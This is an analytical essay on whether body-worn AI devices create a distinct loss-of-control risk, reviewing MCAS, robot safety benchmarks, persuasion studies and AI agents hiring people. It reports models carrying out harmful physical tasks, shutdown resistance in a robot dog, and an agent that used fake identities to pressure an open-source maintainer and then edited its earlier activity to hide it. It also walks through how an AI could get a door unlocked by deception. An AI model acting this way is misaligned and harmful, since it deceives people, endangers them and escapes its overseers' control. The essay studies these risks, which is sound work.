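Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash listed nine contributing factors, including reliance on one sensor, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reported that the aircraft had an improperly calibrated replacement sensor and that investigators found nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly if the system malfunctioned.

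Boeing had also assumed, following guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators' conclusion that this assumption was wrong, particularly once MCAS activated repeatedly, and that the crew did not understand what was happening. Boeing's test pilots had practised overriding a false activation in a simulator in 2016, but the Ethiopian crew had to do it while alarms "shook, clacked and lit up throughout the cockpit", in the words of The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions* (2019).

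The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, made seven recommendations to the FAA in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). It was concerned that FAA guidance let manufacturers assume how pilots would react but gave no clear direction on the effect of several alerts at once. The NTSB wanted better methods for checking such assumptions.

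In the House committee's report, its Democratic staff blamed Boeing's engineers for faulty technical assumptions, its managers for a lack of transparency, and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight". Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee replied that the regulations needed repair if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months.

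Faults of this kind fail the first two tests of distinctness. MCAS followed fixed rules and had no aim that could be misaligned, and engineers already knew the remedies: a second sensor, better training and more realistic tests. The harm was large, but the software did not act directly on anyone's body or involve a general-purpose AI model. A faulty exoskeleton might therefore be very dangerous without being an AI loss-of-control risk.

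The mistake about reaction times does apply to body-coupled systems. A designer who gives a muscle stimulator a spoken "stop" command assumes that a startled person, perhaps in pain, will remember the command and say it in time. Mueller and colleagues call for fail-safes in exoskeletons and training for users, and warn that electrical muscle stimulation can strain muscles or cause burns. They also ask whether the user, the hardware engineer, the software developer or the manufacturer would be responsible if a malfunction swung a user's arm into someone else. Responsibility is harder to assign if the device depends on a remote data centre or its maker has stopped supporting it.

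### Attacks, and people who already have access

An attacker could cause an override deliberately. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, discuss what an intruder might want from a brain-computer interface. Stealing recordings of the user's brain activity would violate her privacy but would not override her control. An intruder who took over a wheelchair that she steers by thought could move her somewhere she had not chosen to go. If the interface also stimulates the brain, an intruder could take over that stimulation, which Erler and Müller regard as a threat to the user's "mental integrity".

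They propose security standards for the design of such devices, and liability for manufacturers when a device causes harm for which the user bears no responsibility. They treat hijacking as a possibility and describe no attack on an actual patient. Their chapter is about ethics and does not survey security incidents, so it can't be used to tell whether such attacks have happened.

Such an attack takes control from the user and gives it to another person. It therefore does not fit the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, which requires that the AI system operate outside anyone's control. This distinction affects the remedy, though it may matter little to the victim. The device needs protection from a human attacker, and a better-behaved AI model would not help if the attacker can bypass the model and operate the electrodes directly.

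Devices that use general-purpose models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads, and the model treats them as if they came from its user. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) cites three 2026 studies of this kind of attack on AI systems that interpret images, including ones that control robots. The Chicago suit would be exposed in principle, because it sends photographs of the wearer's surroundings to a language model, although its spoken announcement gives her a chance to refuse the movement. Older implants don't have this weakness, but software agents do, since they can pick up planted instructions from a web page.

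Some people could misuse a device without breaking into it. Mueller and colleagues point out that an employer with a deadline might override a system that enforces regular breaks by moving a typist's hands away from the keyboard. They also imagine a government turning a system that prevents violent actions into a tool of oppression. Better encryption would not prevent either misuse, because the employer or government would be an authorised operator. The remedies would have to come from labour law, limits on state power and a real right to refuse the device.

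### Robots that comply with requests a chatbot would refuse

Misaligned aims are the most likely of the three causes to create an AI loss-of-control risk, because the AI system itself would be working against its user. Most of the relevant safety tests concern robots that people don't wear. They measure whether a general-purpose model that behaves safely in conversation still behaves safely when it controls a machine.

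Lindahl (2025) describes an early set of tests in which robots helped in a kitchen or assisted an older adult at home. The researchers prompted the models, openly or by implication, to follow instructions involving physical harm, abuse or unlawful behaviour. Every model failed, and the researchers called for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine. Their paper first circulated in 2024, so the models they tested are now old.

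Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, tested seven much newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used five tasks, including putting a can of compressed air on a burner, putting a power bank in water and stabbing "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll. They kept each task the same but had the model only write text in some conditions and control a two-armed robot in others, first in simulation.

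| What the model did | Share of requests refused on safety grounds |
|---|---|
| Gave a user instructions in text | 73 percent |
| Wrote a plan in text, as a robot's controller | 84 percent |
| Wrote code to control the robot | 25 percent |
| Directed the grippers from camera images | 19 percent |
| The same, with a list naming the objects | 18 percent |
| Directed the joints from camera images | 19 percent |

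The results on a real robot were similar. Six models refused 18 percent of 612 trials in which they directed the grippers, and three models that directed the joints refused 41 percent of 252 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, refused every request in text but none of its trials on the real robot.

Some of this happened because the models misidentified objects. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol described the doll as "a white bag-like object" or "a bag of pink food", and a model that takes the doll for a bag has no reason to avoid harming it. But telling the models what the objects were did not help. In text, models in the role of robot controller refused to put the power bank in water in 68 of 70 samples. They never refused when given the same list of objects and control of the simulated grippers. In other trials, the models recognised the objects but did not work out the consequences. They never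 mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability in the 174 runs in which they complied with the burner task.

Sun and colleagues conclude that safety training in text has not carried over to action. That fits their results, though they used only one wording for each task, ran few trials in each condition and relied on another AI model to label the simulated trials. A robot that does not refuse a harmful task may still fail to complete it. Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control of a robot arm in three household tasks. The model did not refuse in any of the 15 trials but completed the harm in only four, including one in which it released a vitamin tablet into a children's snack bowl.

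Each of the 11 tasks in Alt's benchmark, SayDo, combines a harmless-sounding instruction with a danger in the scene, such as a request to prepare a buffer solution when the two stock bottles contain bleach and hydrochloric acid. Alt tested six models in six settings, from a chat about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm. Across all the models, they took the unsafe action in 14 percent of dangerous tasks in chat and 47 percent in the simulator.

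The increase came from three models whose developers publish their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 2 to 80 percent, Kimi K3 from 12 to 80, and Qwen3.8-27B from 42 to 90. The three closed models showed no measurable rise. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, two of the closed models, did not exceed 10 percent in any setting, even though GPT-6 Astra had refused none of Grover's trials.

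How the models controlled the arm may explain part of the disagreement. Alt gave them commands such as "pick" and "pour", records of what each container held, and a way to speak to the operator. Grover's system had models produce one motion after another. This cannot be the whole explanation, because refusals were also rare when Sun and colleagues had models write code with ready-made pick-and-place commands. At present, a model's score on one robot seems a poor guide to its behaviour on another, let alone on a person's arm.

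In 73 percent of Alt's unsafe episodes, the model pointed out the hazard and went ahead anyway. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted that bleach and acid would release chlorine gas, poured them together, and told the operator, "The run sheet asks for exactly this, so I carried it out."

The robot was too obedient, which is nearly the opposite of an override. It did what a person had asked and kept going when the request turned out to be dangerous. A worn device that did the same would injure its user by following her instructions. The experiments give good reason to doubt that a model that behaves safely in a chat will also behave safely when it controls someone's arm, but they do not show a model acting on an aim of its own.

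They also test whether a model resists pressure to continue, but not whether it stops when told to. When a model declined a task, Alt's simulated operator urged it to continue, and models gave way about twice as often when controlling the robot as in chat. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol never gave way, but they also left about a fifth or more of the harmless tasks unfinished. A model controlling a muscle stimulator should refuse a dangerous movement even if the user insists, but it should also stop immediately when she says "stop", and a model could be good at the first and bad at the second.

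Grover proposes a simple safeguard against harmful instructions. Before the first motion, the system shows the model the camera images and asks whether it would carry out the instruction, which adds only one call to the model. The safeguard relies on the difference between what models say they would do and what they actually do. Because the check happens before the movement starts, it would not help the woman whose thumb was already between the blades.

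### A robot that sometimes avoided being switched off

An experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, comes closer to an override. The group's paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, reports that a language model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this less common but did not eliminate it in simulation.

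*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* suggests that unclear instructions, rather than a will to survive, could explain similar behaviour in an earlier test that involved only software. The models were told to finish a task and to allow shutdown, but were not clearly told which took priority. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown, apparently in a misguided attempt to finish the task. The resistance disappeared when the instructions gave shutdown priority, and the same change worked for two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. The paper does not rule out self-preservation, but it finds the test too confounded to provide compelling evidence of it.

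*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but questions whether this supports the much larger claim that future systems will resist when doing so would lead to an existential catastrophe. In the most comprehensive study it examines, telling models to comply reduced shutdown avoidance to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in xAI's Grok 4. The results for the other 12 models could be evidence against widespread resistance.

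An assistant that ignores "stop" to complete a grip is pursuing a misaligned aim, just as it would be if it ignored "stop" to preserve itself. The motive makes little difference to a person whose hand is in the machine, but the developer may be able to fix the first problem by rewriting the instructions and has no such easy remedy for the second.

None of these experiments involved a body-coupled system, so none shows one pursuing an aim of its own. In the Chicago study, the researchers planted the errors that participants had to correct. The case for misaligned aims in worn devices is therefore an inference from robots and software agents, such as the coding agent that deleted a company's database against instructions. The inference is reasonable when the same kind of model chooses the movements, but no one has yet demonstrated it directly.

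A misaligned aim could also make an override harder to deal with than a fault would. MCAS repeatedly lowered the nose, but it could not change its method when the pilots responded. An AI system pursuing a goal might look for another way to reach it, for instance by persuading the user to leave the device switched on. A human attacker can adapt too, but the new element would be an adapting system that came with the device, which the user had chosen to wear and no outsider had corrupted. Security measures that keep intruders out would not remove it. A misaligned aim is the strongest candidate for a new kind of failure that needs a different remedy, but it is also the cause with the least direct evidence.

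### Overrides that do not fit the three causes

A system can override a person even when nothing is broken, nobody is attacking it and it is pursuing the goal its designers gave it. Mueller and colleagues describe an exoskeleton whose wearer wants to lift a child gently. The exoskeleton has the right goal, helping her lift, but it misclassifies the lift as part of a workout and adds force.

They also imagine someone asking a pair of motorised trousers to help her walk, while the device judges that she should walk unaided because she is overweight. If the manufacturer designed the device to make that judgement, its aim is what the manufacturer intended, but the user may still object. Whether such an aim is misaligned depends on whose intentions count.

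Erler and Müller raise a stranger case, in which a recording shows that a harmful command came from the user's own brain. The command might have been an automatic thought over which she had little or no control. A device that acted on it would have read her brain correctly but moved something without her deciding to move it. Better decoding would not solve that problem, and might make it worse by picking up more of the thoughts that people do not act on.

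### The argument in five premises

The following argument for treating body-coupled systems as a distinct loss-of-control risk is a reconstruction. Mueller and colleagues raise something close to each premise in separate discussions of awareness, resistance, dependence and misuse, but they do not combine them into this argument.

1. A body-coupled system can act on its user's body without her assent.
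2. She may not notice that it has done so.
3. She may be unable to stop it.
4. Her wishes may shift in the system's favour, or she may come to depend on it.
5. The effect can reach enough people to matter to society.
6. Therefore, body-coupled systems could create a loss-of-control risk that software-only systems do not.

The first three premises are about a single movement and the person whose body is moved. The fourth is about what happens over weeks or years, when a user who could remove the device may no longer want to, or may no longer manage without it. The fifth is needed to connect an individual's loss of control to the kind that AI policy addresses.

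None of the premises is about what causes an override. A stuck relay could make the first three true, and an attacker could make the first four true by turning up a brain stimulator a little each day. The argument is specific to AI only if the AI system's own behaviour makes some of the premises true, or true more often.

On the 737 MAX, MCAS acted without the pilots' assent, and they could not stop it in time. This satisfied counterparts of premises 1 and 3, although MCAS did not use AI or touch anyone's body. Software-only systems can satisfy counterparts of premises 2, 4 and 5, since a chatbot can influence people without their noticing, make them dependent on it and reach millions of them. Each premise therefore has a precedent in other systems, so if body-coupled systems are distinct, it must be because they combine features that other systems have separately.

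The premises therefore need to hold for the same device. An exoskeleton may be too strong to resist, but its wearer will almost certainly notice it. Brain stimulation might change what someone wants without physically forcing her to act. Evidence that one device satisfies premise 3 and another satisfies premises 2 and 4 would show two separate problems, each perhaps serious, but would not prove the conclusion.

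## Physical force compared with persuasion and instruction

The first premise is that a body-coupled system can act on its user's body without her assent. This supports a distinct risk only if software-only systems cannot do the same. But chatbots have persuaded people to sign petitions, and AI agents have hired people to run errands, so whether the two kinds of system differ in this way depends on what counts as assent.

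Software can force a few movements. A sudden loud noise from a phone makes its owner jump, and a flashing screen can set off a seizure in someone with photosensitive epilepsy. But for almost any useful movement, such as turning a key or signing a form, a software-only system needs the person to make it herself.

### Six routes to a person's actions

An AI system that wants a person to do something could take any of six routes. They run roughly from the one that relies most on her own decision to the one that relies on it least:

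1. Argument: the system gives her reasons, and she judges whether to act on them.
2. Emotional pressure: she still decides, but guilt, fear or urgency leaves her less room to consider the merits.
3. Payment: she decides whether to take the job, and may never learn what it is for.
4. Step-by-step instruction through an earpiece or smart glasses: she decides to follow along, then carries out each step without judging it separately.
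5. Muscle stimulation: the current contracts her muscles, and she decides only whether to wear the device and whether to resist or stop it.
6. Mechanical force: a machine such as an exoskeleton moves her limbs with its own motors, and resisting may achieve nothing.

Parts of this order are debatable. Payment and emotional pressure could be swapped, because someone free to turn down a job has more choice than someone in a panic. The biggest change comes between instruction and muscle stimulation, because the first four routes work only if the person acts, while stimulation or mechanical force moves her unless she prevents it.

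### What argument and pressure achieve

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested AI systems against people who persuade professionally or in competition, across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. The researchers compared the changes in rating with those of people who had chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

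The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had three weeks' notice and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI systems did. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Most of the advantage seems to have come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. AI systems limited to human length and speed did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

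In the fourth experiment, persuaders asked for donations to Save the Children, and participants could give any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Their effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

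A change of opinion does not always lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults in which AI models spent about seven minutes encouraging people to sign a real petition. To sign, people had to enter their names and email addresses on a separate website. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

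The second experiment compared eight strategies, including stirring up emotion and getting people to anticipate regret. All eight raised the share of people who signed, by between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points, and giving people facts about the issue had the smallest effect. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, so the models were mostly getting people to act on views they already held, which is very different from moving them against their will. The petitions also took little effort to sign, and the researchers had paid participants to have the conversation.

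The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes an agent putting pressure on someone who had not volunteered. In July 2026 the institute was testing whether AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. The agents had access to the open internet, and the institute had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations.

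In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused, and the code was not added.

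AISI cautions that it can't yet say how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test, and that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow. But the attack needed a person's approval, and a refusal was enough to block it. An agent that could move the maintainer's finger on the mouse would not have needed to invent anyone to get that approval.

### Borrowed answers and borrowed words

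People also adopt an AI system's answer without much persuasion. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) calls doing so uncritically "cognitive surrender". Its three experiments with 1,372 people used puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

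Some participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 46 percent of the puzzles right. Those with it got 71 percent right when it was correct and 32 percent when it was wrong. They consulted it about half the time and followed 80 percent of the wrong answers it gave them.

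That 80 percent exaggerates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, and people without it got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many of those counted as following it would probably have made the same mistake anyway. The drop from 46 to 32 percent is a better measure of the harm. In another experiment, people rejected wrong advice 42 percent of the time, up from 20 percent, when they received immediate feedback and a small payment for correct answers. People who had stopped checking the chatbot's answers could evidently start again, although they still accepted most of the wrong advice.

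A person can also let a machine supply her words. *A truly human interface* (Corti and Gillespie, 2015) uses the term "echoborg" for someone who repeats aloud what a chatbot writes. In one of its experiments, a graduate student with a hidden earpiece talked face to face with volunteers for ten minutes. A researcher in another room typed the volunteers' words into a chatbot and read its replies into a microphone, and the student repeated them. Only 3 of the 20 volunteers who talked with the student said they felt they had been talking to a machine, compared with 14 of the 21 who read the chatbot's replies on a screen.

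Fifteen of the 20 volunteers suspected that the student was acting or giving scripted answers. *The Body That Speaks*, a later article discussing these experiments, adds that people tended to think echoborgs were acting or had something like social anxiety. A current model would probably be more convincing, because the chatbots of the time were poor at conversation and replies took about four to six seconds to arrive.

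The speaker doesn't have to compose anything. Corti and Gillespie cite research showing that people can repeat speech a few hundred milliseconds after hearing it while attending to other tasks. The chatbot chose the student's sentences, but she had agreed to repeat them and kept control of her mouth, so she could have stopped talking at any time.

### Assistants that people wear all day

An AI assistant in smart glasses or an earpiece falls between a chatbot and a muscle stimulator. It is still software-only because it leaves the movement to the user. But if it has a camera, it can see what the user sees and speak at the moment they reach for something.

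The Chicago suit already has most of what an assistant that gives spoken instructions would need. If its software read the model's tutorial aloud instead of turning it into stimulation, the user could open the window herself and would probably grip it better.

None of the persuasion experiments used a wearable assistant, and their results are mixed. The AI systems that beat the debaters relied on long written replies. Each reply would take two minutes to hear at a normal speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, so speech would remove much of the speed advantage the systems had in text.

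Wearing an assistant constantly could make up for this. In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to influencing behaviour may be getting people to engage at all, since few people outside a paid study will sit through a conversation with an AI that is trying to persuade them. An assistant that someone wears all day already has their attention. The debating study leaves open whether repeated conversations would sustain effects that otherwise fade.

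A wearable assistant would also give advice when there is little time to check it. Someone crossing a road, for example, has less than 30 seconds. In one of Shaw and Nave's experiments, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the correct one only 6 percent of the time, about 12 percentage points lower than without a time limit.

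After months of good directions, a user might turn left without thinking whenever her assistant says "left". An onlooker might struggle to tell her from someone whose muscles the device had stimulated. But if the assistant directed her into a canal, she would only have to stop walking, whereas someone being turned by a stimulator would also have to stop the stimulator.

### Hiring a stranger

An AI agent can also pay someone to do a physical task. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents search for people by location, skill and price and hire them for jobs that need a body. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* gives examples such as collecting packages, inspecting places and signing documents, with typical rates of $25 to $70 an hour. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports that an agent helping to run a convention detected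 that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

It is unclear how much work people do this way. RentAHuman's own page, *Hire humans for any task*, claims more than 787,000 profiles, but that figure does not show how many jobs have been completed. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter describes looking for work for two days and earning nothing. Qazinform found that some jobs had several applicants but remained unfinished, and that people still seemed to be setting up many of the tasks. Artificial Studio (2026), a company blog, retells an investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit* that disputed that AI agents manage human workers on a large scale. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* called the site "probably just a gimmick".

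According to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), an AI agent that hires someone through the platform usually works for a company or a developer, so the hired person may be indirectly following another human's wishes.

Even so, a program can now hire someone through a marketplace to act in person. An attacker who needed someone on the spot used to have to recruit an accomplice, which was slow and risky. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) compares such marketplaces to services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

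A person who carries out a task through a site such as RentAHuman may be an accomplice without knowing it. If she agrees to collect a parcel without being told what it is for, she has had no chance to agree or object to that purpose. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a filter on such a site would have to recognise harmful combinations of harmless-looking steps. It adds that early research found abuse on RentAHuman but that nobody can yet generalise about how common it is.

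### Getting a door unlocked

Suppose an AI system needs a storeroom in an office building unlocked at night. It might open a networked lock without involving anyone, but this lock needs a key, and the caretaker has it.

The system could persuade her by posing as a colleague and messaging her that he has left his medication in the storeroom. She might phone the colleague to check, but if she believes the story, she will find the key, switch off the alarm and open the door without further help.

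The AI could also instruct her through the earpiece that already guides her on her rounds, telling her to go to the second floor, take out the brass key and turn it to the left. It doesn't have to give her a reason as long as she is used to following directions, but she may wonder why the storeroom is now on her round.

With muscle stimulation, the system could turn the caretaker's wrist if she were wearing electrodes on her forearm. It could not walk her upstairs, and she would have to aim the key herself, as participants did with their tools in the Chicago study. The system would first have to persuade or instruct her to go to the door and put the key in the lock, perhaps by asking her to check whether it still fits. The current could then turn her wrist, replacing her decision for a second or so.

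| | Persuasion | Instruction | Muscle stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A way to message her and a believable story | An earpiece or glasses whose directions she usually follows | Fitted and calibrated electrodes, and a key already in the lock |
| Where she can refuse | Before she sets out and at every later step | At every step, if she stops to think | When she puts on the device or approves a movement, and afterwards by resisting or stopping it |
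| What trace it leaves | The messages and her memory of them | Her memory of the directions, and perhaps a recording | Her memory of the movement if she noticed it, and perhaps a device log |
| Whom it can reach at once | Anyone with a phone | Anyone wearing such an assistant | Anyone wearing such a device, at present very few people |

Who gets blamed could depend on the evidence left behind. If the caretaker unlocked the door because she fell for the message, she can show it to the police. If the device's current turned her wrist, a security camera would show her unlocking the door, and unless the device had kept a record, she would have only her word that she didn't choose to.

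Persuasion can also make up for a low success rate by reaching many people. Suppose only one caretaker in a hundred would believe the message and open a door. If the system writes to caretakers in 500 buildings and their responses are independent, the chance that at least one opens a door is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. If the system needs one particular storeroom, the chance is 1 percent. A device that could turn that caretaker's wrist would then be far more useful than a message, because it would work whether or not she believed what she was told.

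### Whether it matters that nobody decided

A caretaker who opens a storeroom because an AI system told her a false story about medication has been deceived, but she still decided to open the door. If the system turns her wrist with an electric current, she has decided nothing, and the system has used her body as a tool. These are different wrongs that need different remedies. A call to her colleague or a rule against opening storerooms at night could protect her from the false story, but neither would stop the current. She would need a switch that cuts the power.

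Deception also bypasses her assent to the burglary, since she thought she was helping a colleague, and the law often treats consent obtained by fraud as invalid. But she did agree to turn the key, whereas under stimulation she agrees to neither the burglary nor turning the key. The first premise therefore identifies a real difference, but only in whether she agrees to the movement. That difference may not matter to the owner of the storeroom's contents.

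The remedy, a cut-off switch, is also new only in comparison with chatbots. Factory machines have long had emergency stops, so the switch does not by itself distinguish a muscle stimulator from a machine tool. A designer can also build in a request for assent, as the Chicago group did. The premise is about what the hardware makes possible if that step is missing or fails.

Persuasion is much more effective than physical force for getting things done. A caretaker who wants to help knows the building and can improvise if the key sticks. She can also invent an excuse for a security guard and come back the next night. Muscle stimulation can produce only a few contractions, in muscles that soon tire. An exoskeleton could supply more force, but not the caretaker's knowledge of which key to use. However, persuasion has to last until the task is done, and the caretaker might change her mind partway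 through.

Muscle stimulation has the advantage over persuasion or instruction when a single movement is enough and the person would never agree to make it. Pulling a trigger or pressing an accelerator, for example, needs no planning. Both a seven-minute conversation and the Chicago suit would be too slow in such a moment.

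## Whether people notice that a machine moved them

The second premise is that the user of a body-coupled system may not notice that it has acted on her body. If an electric current turned the caretaker's wrist and opened the storeroom, she could tell the police about it only if she had noticed. Experiments with muscle and brain stimulation suggest that people can fail to notice, but mostly when the machine does what they were about to do anyway.

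### Causing a movement and feeling that one caused it

Someone's finger may press a light switch because of a command from her brain, an electric current through her skin, or both. She can have a sense of agency, the feeling that "I did this", when a machine caused the movement, and lack it when she caused the movement herself. She may also use other evidence, such as a tingling in her forearm, to judge afterwards who pressed the switch.

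People can be right about one of these and wrong about another. *Preemptive Action* (Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes, 2019) recounts that in tests of Affordance++, the 2015 system that made people shake a can of spray paint, participants attributed the shaking to the can. One said that the can "wants to shake". These participants knew that they had not decided to shake it, but they were wrong about the cause, which was the electrodes.

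The sense of agency also differs from the sense of ownership, which is the feeling that the moving hand is one's own. Muscle stimulation generally leaves ownership intact because the person's own muscles move the hand. A user can therefore feel that the moving hand is hers but that she did not move it.

Kasahara and colleagues draw on the psychologist Daniel Wegner's three conditions for the sense of agency. The intention has to come just before the action, the result has to fit what the person expected, and nothing else can seem to be the cause. None of these conditions requires that the intention caused the movement. A machine could meet all three by waiting until a person has formed an intention, moving her body as she intended, and keeping its own role hard to notice.

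### Ratings and intentional binding

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people about it. Kasahara and colleagues had people rate each movement from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it"). People give such ratings after the movement, so their answers mix what they felt at the time with what they have since worked out. The answers also depend on the wording of the question. If a machine hurries someone into pressing a button, she might agree that she did it but not that she was in control.

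Researchers can also use an indirect measure called intentional binding. A participant acts, an event such as a beep follows after a short delay, and she estimates the delay's length. People tend to perceive the delay as shorter when they feel that they produced the event. If a 250-millisecond delay seems like 200, the binding effect is 50 milliseconds. The participant never has to say who acted, so her theories about the device have less influence on the result.

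But muscle stimulation can make the result hard to interpret. The current may make a person's finger tap a screen, and she may then press a little harder herself. If the beep that follows seems to come sooner, the measure can't show whether she connected it with the machine's tap or her own extra push. Kasahara and colleagues chose ratings for this reason. *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding* later describes a switch-pushing task designed to combine muscle stimulation with the binding measure. Each push follows an earlier movement that can trigger the stimulation. The study used the binding measure to choose when to deliver the current.

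### A tap that comes slightly early

In their first experiment, Kasahara and colleagues attached electrodes to the forearms of 12 people so that a single electrical pulse would make the ring finger tap a touchscreen. Participants had to tap a target as soon as it appeared. In each of 50 trials, the pulse arrived at a random moment from 200 ms before the target appeared to 400 ms after. Motors vibrated against the arm to mask the tingling of the current, which would otherwise have revealed that the device had acted.

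| Trials | Average agency rating, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Pulse as the target appeared | 1.25 |
| Tap about 160 ms ahead of the person's usual reaction | 1.89 |
| Tap up to 80 ms ahead of it | 5.13 |
| Pulse about 300 ms after the target, with no gain in speed | 6.81 |

The researchers then rescaled the ratings from 0 to 1 and fitted a curve to them. Written so that agency falls as the gain in speed grows, the curve is

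A = 1 / (1 + e^(k(g − t₀))).

Here A is the agency rating and g is the gain, meaning how many milliseconds earlier than usual the tap came. t₀ is the gain at which the rating drops to one half, and k sets how steeply it drops. For the whole group, t₀ was about 78 ms and k was 0.017. A gain of 80 ms gives a rating of 0.49.

Kasahara and colleagues chose 80 ms because it gives equal weight to speed and agency. Their subtitle, which describes faster reactions "without compromising agency", is too strong, because the average agency rating has fallen by half at that point. An average of one half can also combine many taps that people felt were fully their own with many that they felt were not. Ratings for gains of up to 80 ms varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.16 on the seven-point scale.

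Participants differed in how abruptly their ratings fell as the gain increased. One participant's fitted rating fell from 0.9 to 0.1 over about 130 ms of extra gain, and that participant reported being confident in every judgement. The same fall required about 370 ms of extra gain for another participant, who was "not always confident".

A second experiment, with 12 new people, found that the current produced a feeling of agency only when people were also trying to move. The pulse now came 160 ms after the target, which is a typical reaction time of 280 ms minus the 80 ms the researchers wanted to gain and the 40 ms the current needed to produce a tap. When participants relaxed and let the current tap for them, the average rating was only 1.1. When they tried to tap as well, ratings were significantly higher, even though the current and its timing were the same.

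The pulse's timing also mattered. When participants tried to tap but the pulse came as soon as the target appeared, their ratings did not differ significantly from those they gave when relaxed. The well-timed pulse was rated higher than this, but lower than a tap participants made themselves. The new group reacted quickly, averaging 229 ms in practice, so the pulse probably sped up their taps by less than the intended 80 ms on average.

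Eight of the 12 participants in the first experiment said, for example, that they had not noticed the stimulation, or that they had felt some of it but still believed they controlled the finger. One said there seemed to have been no stimulation when they answered 7, but in many of those trials the current had moved the finger first. Participants did recognise stimulation that came much too early. When the pulse arrived 200 ms before the target, one said, "it's too fast, it moves before I do".

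Kasahara and colleagues suggest that people take about 200 ms to become aware of an intention, which leaves a short time in which a machine can move someone who still feels that she started the movement. This is plausible, but they did not measure when participants became aware of intending to tap. The stimulation was also easier to miss than it would be with an ordinary device, because the motors masked the tingling and participants had only one action to perform. The researchers did not let participants choose between actions because people are known to make up reasons for a choice after making it.

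Their model lets a designer choose how much agency users feel. They apply it to Wired Muscle, an earlier system that helps someone catch a falling pen by stimulating the catcher's hand when another person's muscles release it. The original timing made the catcher about 190 ms faster than usual, with a predicted agency rating of 0.18. If the stimulation were delayed so that the hand closed only 50 ms earlier than usual, the catcher would still catch the pen and the predicted rating would rise to 0.65. They calculated this and did not test it, but it shows that a machine could do the same job while users were much less aware of its part.

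### Letting the user's own muscle start the movement

A stimulator that fires at a fixed time will also fire when the user has decided not to move. The device in *Myo Action* (Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by waiting until EMG detects electrical activity in the muscle that curls the user's fingers, then stimulating the same muscle about 0.3 ms later.

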